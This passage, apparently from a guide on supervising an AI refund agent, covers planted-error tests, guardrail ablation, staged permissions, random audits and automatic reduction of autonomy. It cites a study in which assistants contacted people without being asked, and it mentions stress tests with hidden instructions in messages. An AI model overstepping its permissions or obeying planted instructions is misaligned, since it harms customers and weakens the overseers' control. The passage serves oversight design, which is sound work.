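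- **Time to find a planted error** shows whether the records are usable. A tester gives a staff member the records of a day that includes, say, a duplicate refund, and times how long she takes to identify it. The result should include people who never find it, because an average over only the successful ones would make the records look better than they are.

How much supervisors check and how confident they feel are poor substitutes for these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained silent defects. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

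Planted cases should be rare enough that staff don't come to expect them. But if one request in 100 is planted and staff receive 50 requests a day, collecting 50 planted cases takes 100 working days. At one in 20, it takes 20 days, but staff may become unusually alert.

The shop should also test the agent with individual safeguards removed, to see how much each one contributes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested an assistant called Fo on tasks that tempted it to contact people without being asked. Three base models avoided this in 45%, 68% and 65% of runs, while Fo avoided it in 93%. The same harness without the guardrails scored 91%, so most of the improvement on this test came from the rest of the harness. The guardrails may matter more elsewhere, for example where they remove private details from a message before it is sent.

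The third view needs a different test, in which the shop could give two groups of staff the same cases and the same limit but show the limit to only one group. If that group checks less carefully than the other, even on cases the limit doesn't protect, the visible safeguard is causing misplaced reliance.

### Widening permissions in stages

In an opinion article, TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, the chief information officer of the technology company Globant recommends "progressive exposure", which means giving an agent more access as its behaviour proves reliable. He argues that tight isolation removes the context an agent needs to be useful. For the refund agent, the stages might be:

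| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose refunds that staff do not see while they decide the same cases | A measured error rate, with a second person settling disagreements |
| Drafts | Prepare refunds for staff to approve | Few unsafe approvals and many benign ones |
| Small payments | Pay up to $50 after an hour's delay | Clean random audits and stress tests, and no way found round the limit |
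| Larger payments | Pay up to $100 for one type of product | The same evidence for that type of product |

Giving an agent more permission does not always make it more useful. If raising the limit from $50 to $100 reduces the share of cases sent to staff from 5% to 2%, the shop saves another 12 cents a case in staff time, but at a 2% error rate it loses up to another dollar a case to larger mistakes. The change would save money only if the error rate were below 0.24%, and the shop would need about 1,250 randomly chosen cases without a single error to be reasonably confident of that. For the furniture shop, the same change might cut the share from 60% to 20%. That would save $1.60 a case, enough to justify the change even at the current error rate.

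The audits have to be random because complaints are a biased sample of errors. A customer who receives money she was not owed is unlikely to report it. Bhatia and Neuman similarly point out that user feedback in general partly measures what people will tolerate.

A clean record in ordinary use is not enough reason to trust an agent. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that some failures appear only when a task combines ambiguity, pressure to get results and the power to act, so a long run without problems can make people overconfident. The shop should therefore test the agent with vague policies, angry customers, hidden instructions in messages and tools that stop working.

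The harness should also be able to reduce an agent's permissions. Rabanser and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's autonomy as signals of its reliability change. The harness could restrict the agent to writing drafts again whenever the model changes, the nightly comparison finds an unexplained payment, or audited errors exceed a set rate. It can make these reductions automatically, but a person should decide whether to raise a limit, because success with $50 refunds is only weak evidence of how the agent will handle $500 ones.
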